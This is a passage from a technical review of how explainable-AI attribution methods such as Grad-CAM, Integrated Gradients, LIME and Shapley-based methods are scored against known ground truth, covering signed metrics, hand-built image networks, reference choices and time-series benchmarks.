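| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
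|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Supports | Supports | Opposes | Opposes | Neutral | Neutral |
| Map A | Supports | Supports | Opposes | Supports | Neutral | Opposes |
| Map B | Supports | Supports | Neutral | Neutral | Supports | Neutral |

The macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. Map A scores 0.80 for supporting, 0.50 for opposing and 0.67 for neutral features, so its macro-F1 is 0.66. Map B scores 0.80, 0 and 0.40, so its macro-F1 is 0.40. The 0/0 problem does not arise here, because every class occurs in the ground truth. The macro-F1 also penalises map B twice for its missing negative values, once in the opposing class and once in the neutral class, where features 3 and 4 are wrongly placed. A map with perfect positive parts but no negative values would still score only 0.56.

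Macro-F1 depends on the threshold as much as ordinary F1 does. If the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.6, map A keeps only feature 1 and its macro-F1 falls to 0.41. A map with every feature labelled neutral can score up to 0.33 if nearly all features really are neutral, so the three separate F1 scores should accompany the average.

### Agreement among the top features

For tables with a handful of meaningful columns, users often look only at the few features with the largest attributions. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes several scores for comparing two such lists. The practitioners interviewed for it had said that they consider two explanations to disagree if the top features have different signs. Let $T_k(a)$ be the $k$ features with the largest absolute values in the map $a$, and $T_k(g)$ the same for the map $g$. Sign agreement is the share of the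 top $k$ that appears in both lists with the same sign:

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{\big|\{j \in T_k(a) \cap T_k(g) : \operatorname{sign}(a_j) = \operatorname{sign}(g_j)\}\big|}{k}$$

Signed rank agreement also requires the feature to be in the same position in both lists. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign, alongside positive and negative. These scores were made to compare two methods, but *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of tabular models, uses them to compare a method with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which serve as the ground truth.

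Suppose the true values are (4, −3, 2, 1) and $k$ is 3. The table compares a signed map, which swaps the first two features and gets the third one's sign wrong, with a map of the correct absolute values:

| Score | Signed map (3, −4, −2, 1) | Absolute values (4, 3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same features in the top 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Same features in the same positions | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 |
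| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.67 |

The absolute values contain no information about direction, yet they match the signed map on sign agreement and beat it on signed rank agreement. They benefit because two of the three top features are positive. If 90% of the top features in a dataset support the output, a method that assigns every feature a positive value can get a sign agreement of 0.90. A high sign agreement is therefore evidence of correct signs only if it exceeds what the method would get with all its values made positive, or if the evaluator computes it separately for supporting and opposing features.

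A coefficient's sign can also be the wrong ground truth for an attribution's sign. A coefficient, like a gradient, gives the effect of increasing a feature, whereas Integrated Gradients and Shapley values compare the feature with its reference. If the coefficient is 2, the feature is −1 and the reference is 0, the feature contributes −2 to the logit, so sign agreement with the coefficient would count a correct attribution as wrong. The evaluator can avoid this by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's difference from its reference.

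### Signed correlation doesn't require negative values

Rank correlation compares the order of all features instead of a short list. The usual choice is Spearman's coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two sets of ranks and equals 1 when the orders are identical. Ranking by signed value should put the strongest support first and the strongest counter-evidence last, while ranking by absolute value should put both above the neutral features.

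| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, positive parts | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| F1, negative parts | 0.33 | 0 |
| Three-class macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation, signed values | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Map B has by far the higher signed correlation, even though it has no negative values. The coefficient depends only on the order of the values, not on where zero lies, and map B correctly ranks the supporting features highest and the opposing ones lowest. Its false attribution of 0.5 to feature 5, which is neutral, raises the correlation because it correctly places that feature above the opposing ones. Without this mistake the correlation would be 0.87.

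A high signed correlation therefore doesn't show that a method can identify counter-evidence. Someone who looks at map B sees three zeros and can't tell that two of them oppose the output and one is irrelevant. But signed correlation is useful for RISE because it can be high without negative values. In the earlier example, RISE correctly ranked the cat above an irrelevant feature and the dog below it, although it gave no negative values. Signed correlation is the only score in the table that reflects this order.

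### Leaving the signed scores blank

In *IECLA*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a model to find the regions of a photograph that support or oppose the emotion a classifier recognises, such as awe or fear. They compare it with nine heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and RISE, on 7,278 images with 53,180 regions. Because the heatmaps contain no negative values, the results table has dashes for their signed correlation, three-class F1 and errors in the amounts. The paper compares these methods only on how well they rank the regions when signs are ignored.

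This rule is better than entering a zero, which readers could mistake for a measured failure, and much better than any convention that rewards an empty negative part. The remaining comparison still isn't fair, because the unsigned ranking places strongly opposing regions near the top and Grad-CAM can't rank them there because of its ReLU. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.03 and IECLA's was 0.59. Part of that gap may come from the ReLU, and part probably comes from training, since IECLA learned from over a million regions whose contributions the researchers had measured in the same way as the ground truth.

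For signed methods, Guo and colleagues use the three classes with a threshold of 0.1. IECLA's macro-F1 was 0.76 on images from five other datasets but only 0.37 on the main test set, little more than the 0.33 that a model could get by labeling every region neutral. The signed correlation hardly changed (0.48 on the other datasets and 0.51 on the main test set). The most likely reason is that macro-F1 depends on how many contributions lie beyond the threshold, which can differ greatly between datasets, while the correlation doesn't use a threshold.

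To score a region in this benchmark, Guo and colleagues blur it, measure how far the probability of the emotion falls, and subtract the average fall for blurred reference regions of similar size, position and shape. If blurring a face lowers the probability of "fear" by 0.05 and the average for comparable regions is 0.20, the face gets −0.15 and counts as opposing, even though blurring it made "fear" less likely. Guo and colleagues state that a negative value means an effect below this average, and they use human reviewers to check whether such regions oppose the emotion. The reviewers agreed with the signs of the measured contributions for about 21% of the regions, and with IECLA's predicted signs for 43%. They judged the photograph, not the classifier, so the low agreement doesn't prove the signs wrong, but it gives little reason to treat every negative value as counter-evidence.

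### Scoring signs against an annotated region

Many image datasets have no signed ground truth, only an outline of the object or the diseased area. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, propose dual-polarity precision (DPP) for such data and use it to compare small and large models. It rewards positive attributions inside the outline and negative attributions outside it. Let $M$ be the annotated region, $a_j^+$ the positive part of an attribution and $a_j^-$ the absolute value of its negative part:

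$$P_{\text{pos}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} a_j^+}{\sum_j a_j^+ + \varepsilon}, \qquad P_{\text{neg}} = \frac{\sum_{j \notin M} a_j^-}{\sum_j a_j^- + \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{DPP} = \frac{P_{\text{pos}} + P_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a map has no negative values, $P_{\text{neg}}$ is 0 and DPP can't exceed 0.5. A signed map with random values also gets about 0.5, whatever the size of the region. If the region covers 30% of the image, about 30% of the positive attribution falls inside it and about 70% of the negative attribution falls outside it, so the mean is about 0.5. The best possible Grad-CAM map, which has no negative values, therefore gets about the same score as a random signed map.

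The effect is visible in results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and applied to photographs of cats and dogs. Relevance rank accuracy, which ignores the missing half, was 0.46 for Grad-CAM and 0.36 for Integrated Gradients. DPP reversed the order, with 0.23 for Grad-CAM and 0.50 for Integrated Gradients, although random signs would also score 0.50. Cedro and Chlebus point out that the scale differs for non-negative methods and give 0 as the baseline for those methods. Under the formula, however, a map with the same positive value everywhere scores half of the region's share of the image. The animals cover about 30% of these photographs, so the baseline for Grad-CAM is about 0.15. Its score of 0.23 is above that, but less impressive than a comparison with 0 suggests.

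DPP can also jump when a map changes very little. If features 1 and 2 are the annotated region, map A gets 0.88 and map B gets 0.40. Giving feature 6 in map B an attribution of −0.001 raises $P_{\text{neg}}$ from 0 to almost 1 and DPP to about 0.90. The amount of negative attribution hardly matters because each half of the score is a ratio. Reporting $P_{\text{pos}}$ and $P_{\text{neg}}$ separately, along with the total negative attribution, would show when this happens.

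A more serious problem is the assumption that counter-evidence lies outside the annotated region. Consider again the skin lesion that a classifier calls benign despite its irregular border. A dermatologist's outline includes the border, so DPP treats negative values there as mistakes. In the six-feature example, suppose the outline contains features 1 to 4:

| Map | $P_{\text{pos}}$ | $P_{\text{neg}}$ | DPP |
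|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (1, 1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counter-evidence omitted: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counter-evidence in the wrong place: (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct map scores no higher than the one that omits all counter-evidence, and the map that assigns the counter-evidence to two irrelevant features gets a perfect score. Even when no counter-evidence lies inside the outline, DPP doesn't distinguish background that lowers the output from background that has no effect. A high value shows that the signs match the outline. To conclude that they also match the model's reasoning, the evaluator needs independent evidence that everything inside the outline supports the output and that the negative features are outside.

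### How much each feature contributes

The last claim is about amounts, so the score should compare numbers instead of marked and unmarked features. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, build small networks with known behaviour and use the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (a_j - g_j)^2$$

where lower values are better. They obtain most of the true contributions $g_j$ by setting inputs to a reference value, so the choice between definitions of relevance affects this score too.

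One of their tests has ten ordinary features and ten that can cancel them, much as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. On the hand-built version, the methods had these errors:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 |
| LIME with lasso regression | 0.092 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 |
| LIME with linear regression | 0.179 |
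| KernelSHAP | 0.470 |

Shapley value sampling uses random orders of the features to estimate each feature's average contribution. KernelSHAP approximates the same quantity, but its error is more than eight times as high. Lee and colleagues attribute the difficulties of KernelSHAP and LIME to the linear models these methods fit. However, KernelSHAP's linear fit would reproduce the exact Shapley values if it used every subset of features, so its error more likely comes from too few samples. The result is therefore evidence against running KernelSHAP this way, not against Shapley values.

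A low error doesn't imply correct signs. Map A has an error of 0.50 and map B only 0.38, although B shows no counter-evidence. Feature 4 causes three quarters of A's error, because an attribution of 0.5 where −1 is correct gives a squared error of 1.5² = 2.25, while an attribution of 0 would give only 1. Squared error thus favours methods that omit counter-evidence over methods that sometimes reverse it. That may suit a user who prefers a missing sign to a wrong one, but squared error doesn't measure whether the method finds opposing features.

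This comparison also requires values in the units of the output. Grad-CAM's values are not in those units, and a gradient is a slope, not a contribution. Dividing every map by its largest value would allow these methods to be included, but it would hide the errors in magnitude that the test is meant to measure. If the true contributions are 4 and 2 and a map gives 2 and 1, both pairs become 1 and 0.5 after rescaling and the error is zero, although the map accounts for only half of the output.

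### Restoring missing signs

The simplest way to include Grad-CAM in a signed comparison is to omit its final ReLU. Fanale notes that later variants such as Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and HiResCAM keep the ReLU, so they need the same change. The weighted sum then corresponds to a linear approximation of the class score around feature maps that are zero everywhere. A negative cell therefore means that, under this approximation, the score is lower than it would be if the feature maps were zero there. Setting the feature maps to zero in a cell isn't the same as greying out the pixels underneath.

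For some networks, these signs can be justified mathematically. If the chosen layer feeds directly into global average pooling followed by one linear layer, as in ResNet-50, the cells' values add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant, so each sign is correct for that cell's activations. The sign may still mislead about individual pixels, because a cell responds to a large part of the image and the enlarged map shows its value only at the cell's own position.

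This is not guaranteed for other networks, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients before multiplying them by the feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with the value 1, and the class score is the first cell minus half of the second. The gradients are 1 and −0.5, and their average is 0.25. Grad-CAM gives both cells 0.25, so the second wrongly appears to support the class, with or without the final ReLU. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so without its ReLU it would correctly return 1 and −0.5.

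A second way to get negative values is to explain the difference between two class scores. In the two-class example, the dog has an attribution of 0 for the "tiger cat" logit alone. For the "tiger cat" logit minus the "boxer" logit, the cat has +2 and the dog −1. Grad-CAM without its ReLU can show both values, because its map for the difference is the "tiger cat" map minus the "boxer" map. With the ReLU, the evaluator needs a second map, for "boxer" minus "tiger cat", to show the dog.

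The ground truth has to change with the target. A ball that supports only a third class would be neutral for the difference between "tiger cat" and "boxer", but it would be counter-evidence for the probability of "tiger cat". A method that gives the ball 0 would therefore be right when the target is the difference but wrong when it is the probability.

The backdoor benchmark provides only indirect experimental evidence on both approaches. Grad-CAM without its ReLU found the trigger about equally well with raw and absolute values, which suggests that few pixels outside the trigger had strongly negative values. When Yang and colleagues explained a contrast between classes, trigger recall stayed about the same for FullGrad and the Integrated Gradients family. Their paper is inconsistent about Grad-CAM, reporting worse results in the discussion but describing them as competitive in the summary.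 Neither experiment checks whether the negative values are correct, because a map could rank every trigger pixel first and have random signs everywhere else without losing any recall.

The colour counter, a hand-built network, allows a direct test because the ground truth for the difference between its "red" and "green" logits is undisputed: +1 for every red pixel, −1 for every green pixel and 0 for the rest. The F1 of the negative parts would show whether Grad-CAM without its ReLU finds the green pixels. Smoothing the ground truth would keep Grad-CAM's coarse grid from dominating the result.

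## Scores of Grad-CAM, Shapley-based and other methods on hand-built image models

Zhang and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on their hand-built colour counter, and Brandt and colleagues compared 14 on their network of logical rules. On both networks, Grad-CAM covers most of the supporting pixels but also many irrelevant ones. LIME, however, ranks first on the colour counter and close to last on the logical network, while Integrated Gradients moves from seventh to first. Most of the differences between the two sets of results come from how the images are built and what each method treats as "absent".

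### Rankings on the colour counter

Zhang and colleagues plot their precision and recall scores and rank the methods by F1. The rankings cover three networks: the colour counter with channels that respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, the same counter without those channels, and the network that counts white pixels on a black background.

| Method | Colour counter, erratic channels | Colour counter, no erratic channels | White-pixel counter |
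|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 1 | Not ranked |
| Information bottleneck (IBA) | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Extremal perturbation | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 3 | Joint first |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 4 | Joint first |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The ranking on the counter with erratic channels uses only positive relevance. Grad-CAM comes last in this ranking, although it passed the test of positive relevance. This is probably because the test compared it with a smoothed ground truth, while the ranking compares every method with the sharp one.

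For the counter without erratic channels, the paper's main text describes a ground truth ranked by positive relevance, but its appendix describes an unsigned ranking. IBA falls from second to last, which suggests that the appendix is right, since IBA never returns negative values and can't do well on an unsigned test with so much counter-evidence. If so, the two colour-counter rankings differ in both the network and the scoring, and the erratic channels alone can't explain a change in a method's rank.

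DeepSHAP, which passed only the unsigned test, found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Suppose an image has 28 red pixels and 72 pixels of other colours, and a map gives each pixel an amount of 1 but chooses its sign by coin flip. The unsigned F1 is 1. For the positive parts, precision is 14/50 = 0.28 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 0.36. For the negative parts, precision is 36/50 = 0.72 and recall is again 0.5, so F1 is 0.59, which is enough to pass. DeepSHAP scored lower than this on negative relevance, so either its signs were wrong more often than coin flips would be or its amounts were uneven.

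Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in VGG-16, where DeepSHAP gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour. They suggest using DeepSHAP to find relevant features but ignoring its signs. This advice fits their results but doesn't extend to Shapley values in general, since earlier work had shown that DeepSHAP breaks some of the mathematical properties of exact Shapley values.

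On the white-pixel counter, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the best possible precision and recall for nearly every image. LRP passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. This 17-layer network was therefore not too deep or too non-linear for these methods. IBA did poorly on it, partly because of blur. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that IBA's training objective, which is designed for choosing between classes, doesn't suit a network with a single numerical output.

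### Scores on the logical network

The test set of Brandt and colleagues has 304 images of 36 by 36 pixels. The table gives binary precision, recall and F1, followed by relevance rank accuracy and the two scores that use amounts of positive relevance. All values are means over three runs, which hardly differed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rank accuracy | Positive compactness | Positive completeness |
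|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Saliency maps | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| DeconvNet | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
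| Occlusion | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| RISE | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. DeconvNet is a predecessor of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM++ had the same scores as Grad-CAM in all six columns.

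The binary scores make several methods look worse than they are. RISE finds every relevant pixel but has a precision of 0.01, so on average fewer than 20 of the 1,296 pixels can be relevant. A method that gives small non-zero values to the rest of the image therefore has a precision close to zero if every non-zero value counts as a mark. This probably happened to KernelSHAP and LIME. Their rank accuracy of about 0.35 is poor, but a random ranking would get about 0.01, so their highest values fall on relevant pixels far more often than they would by chance. Saliency maps rank the pixels almost perfectly, with a rank accuracy of 0.99, but their F1 is only 0.55.

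The gap between saliency maps and gradient × input comes from the dark pixels in each pattern. The designers gave some of these pixels non-zero weights as a trap. Here are five pixels from one pattern whose influence on the class score is 1:

| Brightness | Weight | Ground truth | Saliency map | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | −1 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
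| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The saliency map marks four pixels, two of which are relevant, so its precision is 0.5, close to the 0.49 in the full test. Multiplying the map by pixel brightness removes the two irrelevant pixels.

Saliency maps and gradient × input have the same recall, 0.72, probably because both use the gradient at the image itself. When both inputs of an OR neuron are active, the neuron is saturated, so the gradient is zero and neither input gets any attribution. With Integrated Gradients, the inputs get some attribution from the first half of the path from the black image, before the neuron saturates.

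The known relevance values also favor Integrated Gradients, because with a black reference the method multiplies a pixel's brightness by the network's weights, as the definition of relevance does. Its F1 of 0.85 shows that it handles the network's logic well, but part of its lead over methods that don't multiply by brightness comes from that definition.

Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did much worse on negative than on positive relevance. Compactness fell from 0.70 to 0.44 for guided backpropagation and to 0.47 for SmoothGrad. Completeness fell from 0.76 to 0.61 for guided backpropagation but only from 0.77 to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad mainly errs by presenting many pixels as counter-evidence when they are not, so a user looking for evidence against a prediction would have to discard roughly half of what it shows. The trap pixels can't explain the difference between the signs,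 since they attract false values of both kinds, and Brandt and colleagues don't give a cause.

### Coarse grids, windows and superpixels

Grad-CAM's precision of 0.04 comes mostly from its low resolution. The last convolutional layer of the logical network has a grid of 3 by 3 cells, so each cell covers 12 by 12 = 144 pixels of the image. Since fewer than 20 pixels are relevant on average, a map that evenly filled exactly the right cells would have a precision of at most about 0.13. Enlarging the grid also blurs the map, which lowers precision further.

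Classifiers for photographs have finer grids. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 1,024 or 256 pixels. Cells of this size matter little when a dog fills half the picture, but they are a serious problem for tracing the irregular border of a skin lesion. Earlier layers can have 56 by 56 cells, but their maps are noisier and less specific to the class. Domeniconi and colleagues propose multiplying the maps from early and late layers pixel by pixel, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. This sharpens the map but can't restore a region that one of the maps missed.

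Comparing Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients compares two layers as well as two methods. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, argue that this skews the results, and they evaluate all methods at the same layers. Neither study of hand-built networks matches the layers in this way. The difference between 0.93 and 0.04 is a fair guide for choosing between the standard versions of the two methods, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM's formula is that much worse.

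Methods that cover up parts of the image have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues ran occlusion with a window of 5 by 5 pixels. If the window covers one red pixel and 24 background pixels, the count falls by 1 and all 25 pixels share the credit. Overlapping windows reduce this error but don't remove it. Extremal perturbation requires the user to set the mask size in advance, and the researchers chose 10% of the image. If the winning colour takes up 4% of an image, even a mask that contains all its pixels has a precision of 0.4.

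LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel (a patch of the image) the same value, so the segmentation limits how accurate its map can be. Suppose the target is the difference between the "red" and "green" logits, and a superpixel contains five red and five green pixels. Greying it out lowers both logits by 5, which leaves the difference unchanged, so LIME gives all ten pixels an attribution of 0. If the two colours were in separate superpixels, these would get +5 and −5.

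Zhang and colleagues found clear differences between two common segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb. A newer algorithm, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), made LIME substantially more accurate on the colour counter. SAM also produced cleaner LIME maps for VGG-16 and for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small squares and relates them to each other. Cleaner maps are only weak evidence of accuracy, because SAM's segments follow object outlines whether or not the network uses them.

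LIME's dependence on segmentation also explains why its rank varies so much. If the superpixels follow the four large patches in the colour counter's images, LIME can reach a positive F1 of about 0.67, the score of an evenly filled patch. That may well be enough for first place, though it is well short of a perfect score of 1. In the logical network's images, the relevant pixels hardly ever touch. Once the images are enlarged, at most one pixel in each 2×2 block can be relevant, so a superpixel made of whole blocks can't have a precision above 0.25, and usually has far less.

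KernelSHAP has the same limit when its features are superpixels. They usually are for images, because treating each pixel as a feature would take too many queries. Its scores on the logical network are almost identical to LIME's, which suggests that shared superpixels caused most of its errors. The results are good evidence against using KernelSHAP to find isolated pixels, but they provide little evidence about exact Shapley values.

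### Irrelevant copies and missing concepts

Some errors would remain even at full resolution. In one class of the logical network, the example concept must appear at a particular position in the 3 by 3 grid. If an image also contains the concept at two other positions, the later layers don't use those two copies, so only the copy at the required position affects the class score.

Grad-CAM nevertheless highlights all three. The feature map for this concept is 1 in three cells and 0 in the other six. The gradient of the class score is 1 in the required cell and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the nine cells and multiplies the whole feature map by the result, 1/9. Each copy therefore gets 1/9, which rescaling turns into 1. If two people stand in a photograph and the classifier uses only the one on the left, Grad-CAM could highlight both for the same reason, while HiResCAM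 would highlight only the person on the left.

Evidence from absence causes a different error. In the class that requires the concept to be missing from four positions, the neurons that detect it output 0, the NOT neurons turn this into 1, and the class score is 1. To explain the score, a gradient method works backwards:

1. The class score passes a gradient of 1 to each NOT neuron.
2. Each NOT neuron has a weight of −1, so it passes back −1.
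3. The gradient reaches a neuron that reports whether the concept is present. Its ReLU is inactive because nothing was detected, so a small change to its input has no effect and the gradient becomes 0.
4. The pixels at the four positions get no attribution.

Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet discard the gradient at the NOT neuron because it is negative. Using a black reference with Integrated Gradients doesn't help, since the concept is missing from the black image too. None of the 14 methods fully explained this class.

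The results were slightly better for the class that requires the concept at exactly one of two positions. Brandt and colleagues argue that a map should show both the concept and the position that must stay empty. Only DeconvNet, KernelSHAP and LIME did so, and only partly. DeconvNet marked the empty position for the wrong reason. The network computes "exactly one" as "at least one, but not both". DeconvNet lets positive gradients through inactive ReLUs, so it reached the empty position through the "at least one" part, where a concept at that position would have counted in favour of the class. It didn't explain the "not both" part, which requires the position to be empty.

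The same rule produces false positives elsewhere. If a concept can take either of two forms, DeconvNet shows both, even when the image contains only one. This helps explain why its recall is high (0.89) and its precision is low (0.41).

### The reference input decides where Integrated Gradients ranks

A black reference represents "feature absent" well on the logical network, because patterns consist of bright pixels and the network detects nothing without them. Brandt and colleagues call darkening the pixels ideal for classes that only require concepts to be present, which cover 240 of the 304 test images. They say it doesn't suit classes in which a concept must be missing, but these cover only 64 images, and in half of those the network also needs a concept to be present. Integrated Gradients would probably score lower on a test set where more images required a concept to be missing.

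On the colour counter, black is the wrong reference. The dark grey background, (20, 20, 20), looks almost black to people, but black activates the erratic channels and this grey doesn't. Suppose an image has four red pixels and 32 background pixels, and that a black pixel raises the "red" logit by 0.5 at half of the positions and lowers it by 0.5 at the others. If the effects simply add up, Integrated Gradients returns these values:

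| Pixels | Number | Grey reference | Black reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, where black raises the logit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red, where black lowers the logit | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Background, where black raises the logit | 16 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Background, where black lowers the logit | 16 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the grey reference, precision and recall are both 1. With the black one, the positive attributions sum to 12, of which 4 are on red pixels, so precision is 0.33. Dividing by the largest value, 1.5, gives a recall of 0.67. F1 is 0.44, below the pass mark, although the network and the image are the same. The background values correctly describe what would happen if black pixels became grey, but that isn't the effect of interest.

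Zhang and colleagues report the same effect. Integrated Gradients gave the background seemingly random positive and negative values with a black reference, and its precision rose markedly with the true background colour. Occlusion also improved, though its window still limited its precision. The appendix is inconsistent about which reference was used for the ranking. The list of settings gives the true background, but the discussion of the results gives black. Black is more plausible, because the researchers use a separate name, IG\*, for the version with the true background.

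The white-pixel counter confirms this most clearly. Its background is black, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference ties for first place on this model. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Integrated Gradients does very well when its reference matches what the network treats as absent, but it can fail when the reference is off by only 20 of 255 brightness levels.

DeepSHAP also used a black reference on the colour counter, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with the true background. The black reference could have caused some of DeepSHAP's sign errors. If a black pixel raised the "red" logit by 2, a red pixel there would get 1 − 2 = −1. But a wrong reference should also put large values on the background, and DeepSHAP's unsigned precision was high, so the reference is probably not the main cause.

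For a trained network, nobody knows which colour means "absent", and there may be no such colour. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reference for a photograph in VGG-16 changed which objects Integrated Gradients and occlusion highlighted. They suggest finding a suitable reference for each image, for instance with a generative model that fills in plausible content. Until such a method has passed a test with known relevance, it is safer to compute the map with several references and distrust anything that appears with only one.

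### An extension to vision transformers

Both hand-built networks are convolutional. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) adds a hand-built vision transformer with its own exact answer key. This is useful because transformers now handle many image tasks and Grad-CAM was designed for the feature maps of convolutional networks.

According to the abstract, methods explain positive and negative pixels with unequal accuracy, highlight every copy of a concept when only some copies count, don't show that a class depends on a feature's absence, and explain non-linear relationships incorrectly. The earlier study had already found the first three problems, and its OR and "exactly one" rules had exposed trouble with non-linear relationships.

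The abstract gives no scores and doesn't separate the convolutional results from those for the transformer, so it doesn't establish that all four errors occur in both architectures. The researchers have released their code, but the university repository's copy of the paper is under embargo until 8 February 2027.

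## How scores vary with architecture, data type and task

The ranking of Integrated Gradients and LIME reversed between two hand-built convolutional networks, mainly because the images and the meaning of "absent" differed. Comparisons between architectures or data types can mislead in the same way. If one study explains a transformer that processes audio and another explains a convolutional network that classifies photographs, their scores may differ because of the network, the data, the settings of the attribution method or the formula for the score. An experiment can show that one of these caused the difference only if it holds the others fixed.

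### Time series in four kinds of network

In a multivariate time series, such as the readings from a hospital monitor, each feature has a value at every time step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) created 70 artificial datasets of this kind for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each series has 50 features and 50 time steps and is mostly noise. In the basic design, they add 1 to a block of values for one class and subtract 1 for the other. This block is the ground truth, and its position is fixed in some datasets and varies in others.

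They trained four networks on these data: an LSTM (a recurrent network that processes the series step by step and keeps a memory), an LSTM with direct access to earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They then applied ten attribution methods to the models with accuracy above 95%.

Their precision and recall weight each feature by its attribution. The evaluator marks the features with the highest attributions until they contain a share $d$ of the map's total. If $K$ is the set of marked features and $R$ the set of relevant ones, then

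$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{j \in K \cap R} a_j}{\sum_{j \in K} a_j}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{j \in K \cap R} a_j}{\sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

Ismail and colleagues compute both for values of $d$ from 0 to 100% and report the area under each curve.

This recall behaves differently from soft recall, because relevant features with no attribution drop out of the denominator. If a map gives one of ten relevant features an attribution of 1 and everything else 0, its weighted recall reaches 1, although it misses nine features. The area under the recall curve is even harder to interpret. In a perfect map, all the attribution is on relevant features, so marking a share $d$ of the total finds a share $d$ of the relevant attribution, and the area is 0.5. A random ranking also gets about 0.5. A map that ranks the relevant features first but leaves half its attribution on irrelevant ones gets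 0.75. The precision column is therefore the one to look at in these results for the temporal convolutional network:

| Method | Fixed block: precision | Fixed block: recall | Moving block: precision | Moving block: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gradient with two-step correction | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

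These scores are poor. In the datasets with normal-sized blocks, more than 35% of the values are relevant, so a uniform map would have a precision above 0.35. If the table covers those blocks, the uncorrected methods did no better than a uniform map. Ismail and colleagues conclude that performance was often similar to random attribution. They don't state how they treated negative values, which could cancel positive ones in these sums.

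Architecture affected precision and recall more than any other factor, and the attribution methods hardly differed. For the LSTM, masking the features that a method ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as masking random ones. The data can't explain the differences between architectures, because the networks all saw the same data. But the networks may have relied on different parts of the block, since a few of its many informative values could be enough for an accurate prediction. This could explain low recall, because a method might leave out parts of the block that the network didn't use. It explains low precision less well, at least when the noise values are independent of each other, because then nothing outside the block helps the network.

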